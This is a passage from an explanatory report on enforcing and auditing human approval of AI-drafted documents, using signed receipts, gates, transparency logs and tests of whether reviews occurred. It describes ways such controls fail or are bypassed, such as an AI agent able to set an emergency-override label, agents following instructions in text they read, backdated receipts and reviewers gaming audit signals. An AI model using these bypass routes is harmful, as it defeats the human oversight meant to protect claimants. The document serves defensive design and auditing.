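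If the directory is back by 9:15, the same receipt passes. If it is still down at 10 p.m., the approval expires and the result changes to refused, so the physician has to review the letter again the next day. A second directory server is probably cheaper than having six physicians approve a day's letters twice.

### Approvals that new changes cancel

Programmers have dealt with edits after approval for years. On GitHub, a project can require approval of each pull request before anyone merges it into the main code. But unless the project also cancels approvals when new changes arrive, a developer can get one version approved and merge another. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could use this to slip in dangerous code just before the merge. A gate that compares digests prevents this without a separate setting.

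A harder problem arises when the approved text stays the same but its surroundings change. GitHub (2023) began marking an approval as stale when the merge base changes, which is usually the point where the author's copy split from the main code. The author's edits may be identical, but the reviewer judged them against different code. Projects that cancel stale approvals then need a new one, although GitHub keeps approvals in most cases where nothing new has come in.

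The equivalent for the insurer is a new test result that arrives in the claim file at 4 p.m. The refusal letter hasn't changed and the approval hasn't expired, so all the checks listed above would pass. To catch this, the gate also has to recompute the digest of the claim file and compare it with the `inputs` digest in the receipt. The insurer should limit this check to medical documents and the policy wording, because if every phone note cancelled an approval, physicians would have to approve the same letters repeatedly.

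Someone also has to be able to cancel an approval by hand. According to GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026), projects using GitHub's newer system of rules have been able to choose which people, teams and apps may dismiss a review since July 2026. This power should be granted carefully because dismissing a review can also remove an objection. The insurer could safely let many employees cancel an approval, since the worst outcome is a delay, but a physician's signed refusal should stay final.

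### Two people for every code change

The SLSA project sets security levels for how organisations produce software. Version 1.2 of its specification, released in November 2025, added a track for source code (SLSA, 2025). At Level 4, the track's highest, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main version of a program. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

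The approvals must cover the final version, including any changes made during the review. Each approval also applies to only one context, so moving reviewed code to another branch generally requires another review. Likewise, a paragraph that a physician approved in one claimant's letter needs a new approval when someone pastes it into another claimant's letter.

A "trusted person" in SLSA must be human, so an AI agent that writes code can't count as one of the two trusted persons, and two people have to review the change. The organisation may instead exempt a "trusted robot", but only if nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. An agent that follows instructions in the text it reads seems to fit that description badly, even if nobody can change its code.

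The specification and the software don't fully agree. SLSA has a prototype tool for GitHub whose documentation follows a draft from June 2025. For Level 4, the tool checks whether the project's settings require:

- a pull request with at least one approval;
- approval from the designated owners of the code;
- cancellation of old approvals when new changes arrive;
- approval of the latest change.

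These settings show that the project had a rule, but not who reviewed a particular change. One approval is also too few when an AI agent wrote the change. A smaller problem is that the specification defines Level 4 but lists only Levels 0 to 3 among the values an attestation can contain. A buyer who needs evidence of two-person review should therefore ask for the individual reviews as well as the level.

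SLSA also lets an organisation claim a control only from the moment it switched the control on, and after any lapse, the claim starts again from when the control is restored. The insurer should likewise record when its gate was running. If an administrator turned the gate off for an hour, the letters sent in that hour may have valid receipts, but the insurer can't say that the gate checked them.

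The insurer may also want to start with the gate in a trial mode. Binary Authorization has a "dry run" setting that lets images run and logs the ones it would have blocked. In the same way, the insurer's gate would log letters without a valid receipt but still let them through. Two weeks of this would show how many legitimate letters the gate would have stopped, for example because PDF software had regenerated a file.

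### Emergency release

Even a well-designed gate will sometimes hold a letter that has to go out. Binary Authorization has an emergency override called breakglass. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, a user adds a label to the deployment file, and the platform runs the image regardless of the policy. The platform logs each use, even if the image would have passed. On Cloud Run, another Google service, Google asks the user to enter a reason.

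The override would be as useful to an attacker as to an engineer. Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* describes a security alert for deployments with the breakglass label. The alert identifies the account and program involved so that someone can investigate.

The label's location is a weakness because anyone who can write the deployment file, possibly including an AI agent that deploys software, can apparently use the override. An older form of the label also still works, so a company that searches its files only for the current form could miss some overrides. The insurer should keep its override out of the mail job, where the AI or a clerk could set it.

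The insurer also has to decide which problems an emergency release can override. In California, a manager can't waive a missing signature, because only a suitable health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The insurer should limit emergency release to undetermined results, where a physician has approved the letter but the gate can't complete its checks. If no physician is available before the deadline, the insurer can approve the treatment, because that law doesn't require a physician to make approvals.

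A workable rule for the insurer might be:

- Two people on a short on-call list have to agree. One is a physician who is qualified to decide the claim, and neither of them requested the letter.
- Each of them signs with their own security key and gives a reason.
- The release covers one letter, identified by its digest, and expires after an hour.
- The gate stores it as an emergency release, so that nobody later counts it as a normal review.

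Releasing one letter without a receipt is safer than exempting a person from the gate. The SLSA prototype relies on a GitHub list of accounts that may bypass the rules. The exemption is intended for deleting code that a company must remove for legal or privacy reasons, but according to the prototype's documentation, nothing technical prevents those accounts from using it for something else.

On the next working day, a physician who wasn't involved should compare the letter with the claim file, and an administrator should run the checks that the gate couldn't finish. If the directory shows that the original reviewer had lost her access, the insurer has sent a letter without a valid approval. It should have another physician decide the claim again and contact the claimant if the decision changes. Someone should also fix whatever caused the emergency. If the insurer uses the override every week,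 staff have probably started to treat it as the normal way to send a late letter.

### Drupal's review box

The news site with AI-drafted council reports may also need a gate if it relies on editors' reviews to avoid labelling them. If it runs on Drupal, a widely used system for managing websites, it could install a module called AI Disclosure. The module is still in development, and Joseph (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Labels in Drupal* that its second beta came out on 28 October.

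The Drupal module doesn't block publication. According to *AI Disclosure*, it "records a decision and shows it" but doesn't make or check the decision. No setting or permission in Drupal's *Configuration* makes publication depend on a review.

Drupal's *The disclosure field* describes a "Reviewed by a person" checkbox. Ticking it opens a required field for the person or organisation with editorial responsibility. If there is nobody to name, the editor has to untick the box, and the article keeps its label. This is a sensible check that the form is complete, but the editor could tick the box without reading the article.

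The box can apply to articles no editor has opened. Drupal's *[Meta] ai_disclosure*, the plan for the module, describes reusable profiles that include the review setting and the name of whoever is responsible. A site can make a profile the default for a whole category of content, and articles that use the default store no disclosure record. A careless administrator could therefore use a single setting to mark every council report as reviewed.

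In Schrock's terms this is "evidence only", and it is weaker evidence than a receipt because no reviewer signs a digest of the article. The site needs a separate control, such as letting only editors publish and limiting the AI's account to saving drafts. Its operators should also check the finished pages. Joseph tested a page template that hid the visible label but kept the machine-readable disclosure, so a site could record the right decision and still not show it to readers.

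### What the court record shows in the Florida case

The Florida lawyer's petition is a good test for a gate because he apparently filed the wrong version of a document he had checked. Hopkins first attributes this account to the lawyer but then treats it as fact, writing that the workflow "included human checking", which is more than the court record supports.

According to its opinion in case 4D2026-1787, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal dismissed the petition on 30 June 2026 and ordered the lawyer to explain why it shouldn't punish him. On 10 July, he accepted responsibility and pointed out false citations that the court hadn't listed. In its opinion of 12 August, the court wrote that he had "allegedly" checked and corrected the draft. It didn't decide whether he had, because his failure to verify the citations in the document he filed was enough to refer him to the state bar.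 The published opinion was still open to a motion for rehearing. The case also appears as "JMOR Prop v. Kirzner" in a weekly list of decisions from the law firm Carlton Fields.

The court's approach fits the rule on signing, which the Florida Supreme Court amended in 2026 so that whoever signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This representation is about the filing itself, so careful work on another draft doesn't satisfy it.

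If the lawyer's account is accurate, he picked up the wrong version while making his final edits. A gate would have blocked that uncorrected draft only if he had signed before those edits. If he had signed afterward, the receipt would have covered the wrong draft, and the gate would have let it through.

The best protection against that is to show the signer what has changed since the version they last checked. SLSA similarly requires that code reviewers get a clear view of what a proposed change would do. The lawyer would have expected a few small edits and instead seen that all the false citations he had removed were back.

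Unless the court's filing system checked receipts, his gate would also have been middleware, and he could still have logged in to that system and uploaded the draft by hand. He promised the court that in future he would confirm he has the correct draft before filing, which relies on the same person noticing the same mistake. A receipt for the corrected draft would at least have given the court better evidence than a document he produced afterwards, provided someone other than the lawyer had recorded when he signed it.

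## Storing receipts so that outsiders can check them

The Florida lawyer's receipt would have been good evidence only if someone else had recorded when he signed it. The insurer has the same problem. Suppose a claimant sues in 2029 over the refused heart scan, and the insurer produces the cardiologist's receipt. The insurer couldn't have forged her signature, because the key is on her own device. But the insurer decided which receipts to keep, and its software filled in the time. It could have deleted a colleague's signed rejection of the same letter, or asked the cardiologist last week to sign a receipt dated 2026.

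Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, traces the usual remedy, an independent witness, back about 5,000 years to Mesopotamian contracts on which named third parties put their own seals as witnesses. A record is more convincing if whoever made it was present but independent of the people it concerns.

### From signed files to independent witnesses

If the insurer keeps each receipt as a separate signed file, an auditor can detect a change to the receipt or the letter, but not the deletion of the whole file.

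In a chained record, each receipt contains the digest of the one before it. If the insurer deletes receipt 212, the digest in receipt 213 no longer matches the receipt before it. How much this helps depends on who signs. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) describes a format in which the company signs every receipt with its own key, so an insider with that key can delete one and re-sign all the later ones. In Schrock's format, the physician's signature covers the link to the previous receipt, so to hide a deletion the insurer would need new signatures from every physician who approved a later letter. But a chain doesn't reveal the removal of the most recent receipts, because no later receipt refers to them.

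The software also has to compute the links consistently. Gomes Marques's July draft builds on the format in Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026), but computes each link from the previous receipt's content without its signature. Farley's August revision includes the signature. A chain that follows one rule fails verification under the other, so the insurer should record which revision its software uses.

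A trusted timestamp adds evidence that a record existed by a certain time. The insurer sends a digest to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the letter. OpenTimestamps instead records digests in the Bitcoin blockchain. Gomes Marques's draft requires at least one of these methods and allows up to seven days for the Bitcoin record. It also lets a company run its own time-stamping authority, which would do little to convince a claimant, so an auditor should ask who runs the authority.

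A timestamp shows that a receipt existed by a certain time. Gomes Marques recommends getting one at least every 24 hours, but a midnight timestamp can't show that review came before delivery if the letters left at 9 p.m. The insurer should combine the day's receipts into one digest, have an outside authority timestamp it at 8:55 p.m., and only then start the print run.

A transparency log is an append-only record, public or shared, in which outsiders can detect later changes. The log's operator periodically signs a checkpoint, which contains the number of entries and a single digest computed from all of them. Anyone who saved an old checkpoint can ask for a consistency proof, a short list of digests showing that the current log starts with the same entries in the same order. If the insurer has removed receipt 212 since that checkpoint, it can't produce a valid proof.

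Independent witnesses strengthen the log by also signing its checkpoints. Before signing, a witness checks the operator's signature and any required consistency proof from the last checkpoint it accepted. Under Schrock's draft, independent operators need separate management, keys and points of failure, so three servers in the insurer's own data centre don't qualify. The insurer could ask its auditor, a medical society and even a competitor to act as witnesses. The checkpoints would show the competitor how many receipts the insurer had logged, but nothing about the claims.

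### Checking one receipt in a log of eight

Suppose the log holds eight receipts and the cardiologist's is number 6. The log software computes a digest of each receipt, then a digest of each pair of digests, and continues until it reaches a single digest, called the root. This structure is a Merkle tree:

```
                      root
               /                \
           h1234                h5678
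          /     \              /     \
        h12     h34          h56     h78
        / \     / \          / \     / \
      h1   h2 h3   h4      h5   h6 h7   h8
```

The auditor has receipt 6 and a signed checkpoint that contains the root. To confirm that the receipt is in the log, the auditor needs three more digests: `h5`, `h78` and `h1234`. The calculation is:

```
h6    = SHA-256(00, receipt 6)
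h56   = SHA-256(01, h5, h6)
h5678 = SHA-256(01, h56, h78)
root  = SHA-256(01, h1234, h5678)
```

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, receipt 6 is in the log. Changing one character of the receipt would change `h6` and every digest above it. The bytes 00 and 01 distinguish receipts from pairs, so nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a receipt. These rules come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Farley uses the same rules within a single receipt to let someone reveal one field without the others.

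The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven receipts, and the proof stays short as the log grows. At 400 letters a day, the log would have 100,000 receipts after 250 working days, and a proof would need at most 17 digests, or 544 bytes.

The checking software has to handle log sizes that aren't powers of two correctly. In a log of five receipts, the fifth receipt's proof contains only one digest, but Farley warns that software that pads the tree to eight will require three. Accepting an empty proof for a large log is a more dangerous mistake. The software would then compare the receipt's own digest with the root, and a forged checkpoint could give that digest as the root. Schrock therefore allows an empty proof only when the log contains exactly one receipt.

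### What an offline check can't show

An auditor who has the receipt, the proof, the checkpoint and trusted copies of the public keys can do all this without contacting the insurer, even if it has gone out of business. But Schrock forbids calling the result proof that a receipt is "currently valid", because the insurer may since have revoked the physician's key.

The check also can't rule out backdating. Suppose a thief takes the cardiologist's security key and PIN on 1 March, and the insurer revokes the key on 3 March. On 10 March the thief signs a receipt dated 20 February. The signature verifies, and the key was valid on the date in the receipt. Figuera catches this by comparing the revocation time with the time the log added the receipt, 10 March. Gomes Marques's rule for revoked keys relies on the receipt's own issue time, which the thief chose, so the insurer should also compare the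 outside timestamp with the revocation time. Schrock requires the verifier to return an undetermined result if there is no independent evidence of the order of events.

A receipt that the thief signed and logged on 2 March would still pass, because the insurer hadn't yet revoked the key. The cardiologist would have to go through everything signed in her name since the theft.

A dishonest log operator could also keep two versions of the log. The regulator's version might include a physician's rejection of the letter that the claimant's version omits. Each would have a valid root and signature. If the regulator and the claimant compare checkpoints and find different roots for the same number of entries, the operator's signatures prove that it showed them different histories. Matching checkpoints are less conclusive, because the operator may have withheld a newer one from both.

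An inclusion proof also can't show that a search returned everything. Figuera describes a log operator that returns ten receipts when twenty match the request, and all ten pass every check. Downloading the whole log solves that problem, but it won't reveal a receipt that nobody logged or a letter that nobody reviewed.

### Comparing deliveries with receipts

To detect omissions, Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, recommends comparing the receipts with a record that their issuer doesn't produce. If the insurer uses an outside mailing house, the mailing house's list of the PDFs it received is a good choice. Suppose the list shows 400 refusal letters for one day and the log contains 397 approvals. The auditor matches them by digest:

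| Result | Number | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Letter with a receipt | 394 | Normal delivery |
| Letter without a receipt | 6 | Emergency release, exempt letter or missing review |
| Receipt without a letter | 3 | Expired approval, withdrawn claim or delivery by another route |

Comparing totals isn't enough, because they differ by only three although six letters have no receipt. If the insurer can show that two of the six were emergency releases and that its selection rule exempted another, three letters remain that should have been reviewed. When an action required a receipt and has no valid one, Schrock treats that as evidence that someone bypassed the control.

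Software can compare all 400 letters in seconds. An auditor who checked only 50 at random would have about a one-in-three chance of finding any of the three. The auditor should also check that each receipt appeared in the log before the mailing house got the letter, because a later receipt doesn't show that the review came first.

The mailing house has no record of letters that clerks printed and posted from the office. To find those, the auditor can start from the list of refused claims in the insurer's payment system, or from appeals. A claimant who appeals usually has a copy of the letter, which the insurer can't alter. If the letter includes the random reference number suggested earlier, the auditor can use that number to look up the receipt, even from a paper copy.

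### Signatures from the receiving system

The mailing house could also sign its record. In Sello, a protocol that Figuera proposes, the service that receives a request from an AI agent signs a receipt for it. The service then encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log with independent witnesses. Even someone who controls the agent and all its records can't forge the service's signature.

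Sello doesn't record human approval, so the insurer would still need the physician's receipt. If both receipts contained the letter's digest, an auditor could match them without relying on the insurer's account of what it sent.

Receipts take negligible computing time. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the time to reach a real log. Adoption is a much bigger obstacle, and Figuera puts adoption at zero because services have no particular reason to issue these receipts. The insurer is in a better position than most, since it pays the mailing house and can require receipts in the contract. Requiring receipts wouldn't help if the mailing house colluded with the insurer, or if a clerk bypassed the mailing house.

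### Hardware evidence about the AI system

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) compares a company's signed records to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and evidence from hardware to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

Sokolov's design uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores measurements of the software a computer loads. The chip signs those measurements together with a digest of the AI agent's output and a fresh random value from the verifier. The verifier then compares the measurements with those of the approved system.

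In a small experiment, the check passed when the measurements were correct and the random value was new. It failed when Sokolov changed the measurement representing the AI model, reused an old signed result or substituted a different output. But Sokolov emulated the chip in software and used a made-up digest instead of computing one from a real model. The experiment therefore shows that the steps work together, but doesn't establish whether real hardware would withstand an attack.

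Like Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, this would give the insurer evidence of which model drafted a letter. It wouldn't show that a physician reviewed the letter.

### Comparing the published formats

Several drafts use "receipt" to mean different things. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) distinguishes receipts for delegation, policy decisions and human approval, among others. In the format from *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), the user signs a list of permitted actions before the agent starts, so the receipt is evidence of advance permission rather than of a review of the agent's output.

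The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published SCITT, a more general architecture for transparency logs, as RFC 9943. Its users decide what each entry means, so a SCITT log could hold the physicians' receipts. As of May, Figuera had found no draft from the SCITT working group that applied the architecture to AI agents' use of tools.

| Format | Who signs | What they sign | Human approval | Maturity in December 2026 |
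|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMILIA, by Schrock | The approver; the log operator signs checkpoints | One exact action and the conditions of its approval | Yes | Individual draft, revision 12; expires 17 February 2027 |
| Acta, by Farley | The operator of the access control software | A decision to allow or deny an agent's use of a tool | Only a note that the action was awaiting approval | Individual draft, revision 3; expires 2 March 2027 |
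| Asqav, by Gomes Marques | The company | Similar decisions, with a required chain and timestamp | An unchecked reference to an approval | Individual draft, revision 7; expires 21 January 2027 |
| Attestation receipt, by Chueayen | The issuer of the receipt | Whether a request could go to the model, with the request's digest | No | Individual draft, revision 2; expires 9 February 2027 |
| Delegation receipt, by Nelson | The user | The limits on what an agent may do | Advance permission only | Individual draft, revision 10; expires 15 December 2026 |
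| SCITT | The author of each statement; the log operator confirms its inclusion | Any statement | Only if the statement contains one | Published RFC |

None of the five individual drafts carries IETF endorsement. EMILIA is the only format in the table that requires a reviewer's own signature on one exact action. Chueayen's receipt contains a digest of the request to the model but none of the model's answer, so it couldn't reveal a change to the letter. Asqav can record an approver's name, but the software doesn't verify that person's identity or authority. An earlier version of the draft also requires a receipt's issuer to be a legal entity and not a natural person, as Gomes Marques explains, so a physician couldn't issue one herself.

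### EMILIA's proofs and independent testing

Schrock is fairly candid about the evidence for EMILIA. Formal models of the approval process, which a computer checks exhaustively or by proof, support claims such as that nobody can approve their own request or reuse an approval. In one model, the checking software verified ten properties of the whole sequence from signature to action. It also found attacks on two deliberately weakened versions. One lacked the one-time step described earlier, and the other accepted an outdated or inconsistent list of who had authority.

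The proofs don't cover the reviewer directory, the log checkpoints, the link between a device's signature and the approval, or bugs in a particular product. Revision 12 added a proof that if a system accepted an approval before someone stole the key, the genuine approval had already taken place. That proof doesn't help an auditor who finds an old-looking receipt with no independent record of when the system accepted it.

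The reference software includes verifiers in JavaScript, Python and Go, which agree on the published tests. Schrock counts this as a consistency check, not as independent implementation, because all three are in one repository. The separately written verifier, in Rust, passed 164 tests in July. The test collection has grown since then, and Schrock doesn't yet accept the Rust verifier as a strict "clean-room" implementation, meaning one built from the specification alone.

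If the same people write the specification, the software and the tests, they can make the same mistake in all three. Before relying on the format, the insurer's auditor could have a programmer write a verifier from the specification. The programmer should then compare its results with those of the reference software on both valid and altered receipts.

### Keeping and sharing the records

A receipt from 2026 will be of little use in 2032 if the insurer has lost the letter or the physician's public key. For each letter, the insurer should store the PDF, its attachments, the AI's draft, the receipt and the policy text. It should also store the directory entry, the log proof with its checkpoint, and the complete response from the time-stamping authority. It should keep all of these for the longest period that any applicable law requires, which is six years in Gomes Marques's list. Public keys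 must stay available for just as long, even after the insurer revokes them.

Some signatures may become forgeable during that time. Chueayen warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge signatures made with Ed25519, the method in that draft. SHA-256 should hold up better. Farley estimates that such a computer would still need about 2^128 steps to find an input that matches a given digest. If several witnesses stored a log's root before such computers existed, they could still show that a receipt in that log was made before then. The insurer should also renew its timestamps with newer methods before the old ones become weak. *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* (Schrock, 2026), a companion draft, covers preserving approval records over such periods.

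A claimant should get their own letter, its receipt and the log proof. An auditor or regulator may need the whole log and the claim files, under confidentiality rules. The public needs only the checkpoints. If the insurer published every receipt, outsiders, not just the employer, could count each physician's refusals. Encryption doesn't hide everything, since Sello's encrypted receipts still reveal which service signed and which receipts belong to the same authorisation.

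### Deleting personal data

Removing an entry from an append-only log breaks later proofs, so the log should contain digests and no names or medical details. When a claimant has a legal right to erasure, Gomes Marques requires the company to delete the underlying data and keep the receipt. Gomes Marques writes that the May version of the draft also forbids discarding that data during the retention period, so the two rules can conflict. The insurer should get legal advice on which duty prevails before deleting a letter it may need in court.

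The insurer also has to delete any salt it used, or someone who has the salt could still test guesses against the digest. Farley recommends a new salt for every field of every receipt, which lets the insurer delete one claimant's salts without affecting anyone else's records. If the insurer hashed guessable data without a salt, the digest may itself be personal data, even after the insurer deletes the original.

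After the deletion, the receipt shows only that a physician approved some letter at a certain time. If the claimant kept the original PDF, an auditor could still compute its digest and match it to the receipt. A paper copy wouldn't be enough, because scanning it produces a different file.

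## Testing whether recorded reviews really took place

Long before AI, organisations had records of reviews that never took place. The cardiologist's receipt for claim A-17 can pass every check described so far even if she never read the letter, so an auditor has to test whether the review took place.

### Mortgage robo-signing

In many US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home, and one of its employees swears in an affidavit that they know the facts of the loan. In the summer of 2010, several of these employees had to testify about their work. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes the practice that worried people afterwards, in which a few employees signed very large numbers of affidavits and other foreclosure documents.

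One of them was Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage, whose parent company is now called Ally Financial. ABA Journal reported that he received about 10,000 documents a month, which left him 1.5 minutes for each, and that he admitted signing them without reading them. Ally then halted evictions in 23 states. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that he had three days of training, with no written materials, and that his only role in foreclosures was signing.

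A lawyer also showed him an affidavit from ten months earlier. He recognised his signature but didn't remember signing it. That alone proves little, because a diligent physician who approves 70 letters a day wouldn't remember one from last February either. So the insurer can't rely on its physicians' memories if a claimant sues.

National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans* reports that a Bank of America manager signed roughly 8,800 documents a month, and that the bank expected staff to process as many as 50 an hour. That is 72 seconds each, the same pace as one physician handling all of the insurer's letters. At Wells Fargo, the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG, 2012) examined 21 loans and found that all 21 had affidavits whose signers had not verified the facts. If the auditors chose those loans at random, they could be 95% confident that the same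 was true of at least 87% of such loans.

ProPublica reported that GMAC and other banks acknowledged filing false affidavits and said they had since tightened their procedures. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 state attorneys general. The Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* describes new standards against robo-signing and an independent monitor who would oversee quarterly reviews and publish reports. A servicer that broke the terms faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or up to $5 million for some repeat violations.

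### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna disputes the average of 1.2 seconds per claim from the 2023 investigation of its bulk denials, but other figures in the investigation allow a rough check. According to an internal scorecard that ProPublica describes, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If that doctor worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, the average time per claim was less than 10 seconds. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the scorecard.

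Cigna says its PxDx process only compares the code for a procedure with the patient's diagnosis code, and involves no AI or algorithms. The process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims, and medical directors review the rest. Cigna said in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

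The two sides therefore disagree about what counts as a review as well as how long it took. Comparing two codes with a policy may really take only a few seconds, but it can't reveal anything that appears only in the patient's file. Cigna refused to pay $350 for one patient's vitamin D test, but an outside doctor who read the medical record seven months later found the test necessary. Appeals reveal few such errors, since Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of patients would file one. An insurer should write down what a physician has to examine, because otherwise an auditor has no standard to test the review against.

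The lawsuit hasn't settled the matter. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for denied benefits but let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed to file arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

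### Ordinances in Kingsland, Georgia

In March 2026, the council of Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people, voted 3–0 to adopt rules for data centers. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how the city wrote them. The reporter, Steven Hsieh, used a public records request to obtain 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from the city manager, Lee Spell. On 23 December 2025, Spell asked ChatGPT to rewrite another county's proposed regulations for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute and went on to write and edit most of the final text.

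Some other sessions lasted only three minutes, and the text then went on the council's agenda, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). An anti-discrimination policy passed four days after ChatGPT wrote it, with only the contact details changed. Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing.

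A short drafting session doesn't contradict him. The sessions show how long ChatGPT took to write the text, but someone could have printed it and studied it for a week. In the case of the data center ordinance, 76 days passed between the first draft and the vote. Unchanged text doesn't prove neglect either, since a careful reader may find nothing to change.

The mistakes in the ordinance are stronger evidence. It used a zoning district that the city reportedly doesn't have, and the city's water superintendent didn't recognise one of its water fees and called another a mistake (Downing, 2026, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*). By May the city was considering a 90-day suspension. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) quotes a public notice in which Spell apologised and which included the statement that "more work needs to be done".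 The council later rescinded the ordinance.

Even with these mistakes, a review may have taken place and missed them. But the water superintendent would probably have caught the wrong fees before the vote. A record of who had checked which part of the ordinance could have shown the council that nobody who knew the water fees had looked at them.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic suspects that many users click through the permission requests by reflex, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

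The 97% leaves out commands that never produced a request, and 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Comparing approval rates between products therefore requires knowing what the users had exempted.

A high approval rate is also ambiguous. Under the earlier assumptions, the insurer's physicians reject 12 of 400 letters, so they approve 97%, the same rate as Claude Code's users. A physician who rejected 3% of letters at random without reading any would have the same approval rate, and so would a perfect reviewer if the AI were wrong 3% of the time.

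The rejection rate is more informative if the insurer knows roughly how many letters are wrong. A physician who normally rejects 3% of letters and reviews 70 a day has a 12% chance of rejecting none in a day, and about a 1 in 43,000 chance of rejecting none in five days. A week without a rejection would therefore need an explanation, though she might simply have been given easy letters.

Anthropic also tested users' attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

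These people weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than real users. Some of the decline may also have come from fast clickers, who would reach their fiftieth request sooner. And Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the true figure would be reassuring only if the study's 13.6% were very far off.

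### Five signals for an auditor

The insurer's auditor can look for the following signals, each of which has an innocent explanation and gives reviewers something to game:

| Signal | Innocent explanation | How reviewers may adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Very little time between opening and signing | The physician read the claim file earlier | Open the letter, do something else and sign later |
| Few rejections or edits | The drafts are good, or she gets easier claims | Change a comma, or reject a few letters at random |
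| Identical reasons | The same policy clause decides many claims | Have an AI reword the reason each time |
| Disagreement with a blind second review | Careful physicians differ on borderline cases | Take more care with letters that seem likely to get a second review |
| Missed seeded errors | The error was hard to see or didn't affect the decision | Learn to recognise seeded letters and warn colleagues |

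For the first signal, the auditor should look for review times too short to be possible, not for times below the average. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word letter takes 2 minutes to read, not counting the claim file. A signature after 15 seconds needs an explanation, but one after 10 minutes doesn't prove that anyone read the letter. Adding up the times can reveal that some are inflated. If the log shows 20 hours of reviewing in a 7-hour day, the physician had several letters open at once. It also helps to know whether she opened the medical record.

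Edits are easy to count, but they don't prove careful review. The AI Governance Institute recommends at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off entry before anyone approves an AI-drafted document. Adding a comma would satisfy this recommendation, and in the experiment with patient messages, some physicians edited drafts but left the dangerous errors in. In Colorado, a deployer may welcome pointless rejections, because decisions that go against the AI help the deployer show that its reviewers were independent. The auditor should count only changes to the treatment, the decision or its grounds, and compare physicians who are randomly assigned letters of the same type.

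A false reason is stronger evidence than a repeated one that a review didn't take place. Suppose a physician gives "normal stress test, claim file p. 14" as the reason for 50 refusals. The auditor can open page 14 in each file. If it is an invoice in ten of them, the physician almost certainly didn't check those ten files, and this would be true even if she had worded each reason differently.

In a blind second review, another physician decides the claim from the file without seeing the first decision or the AI's letter. How often the two physicians agree is a poor measure of whether the first review took place, because most letters are correct. Two physicians who each reject 3% of letters at random would agree 94% of the time. Two who read every letter, each independently catching 60% of the errors and never rejecting a correct letter, would agree only slightly more often, 97.6% of the time.

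The test works better if it covers only the letters that the second physician rejected. If the first physician reads carefully, she should have rejected about 60% of them too, but if she rejects at random, only about 3%. The insurer should choose letters for this test after she has signed them, so that she can't take extra care with them. Reviewing 20 letters a day a second time, at 6 minutes each, takes 2 hours, which is all the spare time the six physicians have. Assuming 20 working days a month, this would yield about 12 rejected letters a month, so comparing individual physicians would take most of a year.

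### Seeding errors safely

Testing with seeded errors is quicker because the auditor already knows which letters are wrong. The auditor takes a realistic letter and introduces a mistake, such as citing the wrong policy clause, including another patient's test result or omitting an exception for emergencies. A colleague should check that the mistake would matter and that a careful physician could catch it using the file.

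The seeded letter should be a separate file with its own digest and a fictitious claim number. Anthropic instead changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. If the insurer did the same, its software would show the physician one letter while she signed the digest of another, which her signing software is supposed to prevent.

If the physician approves that letter, her receipt is valid and the gate would release the letter. To prevent this, the insurer should give the gate a list of seeded digests that it always blocks. The approval should also name a test system as its audience, so that the live mail system rejects it even if someone forgets to update the list. Afterwards, the auditor should mark the receipt as a test to keep it out of the figures for real letters.

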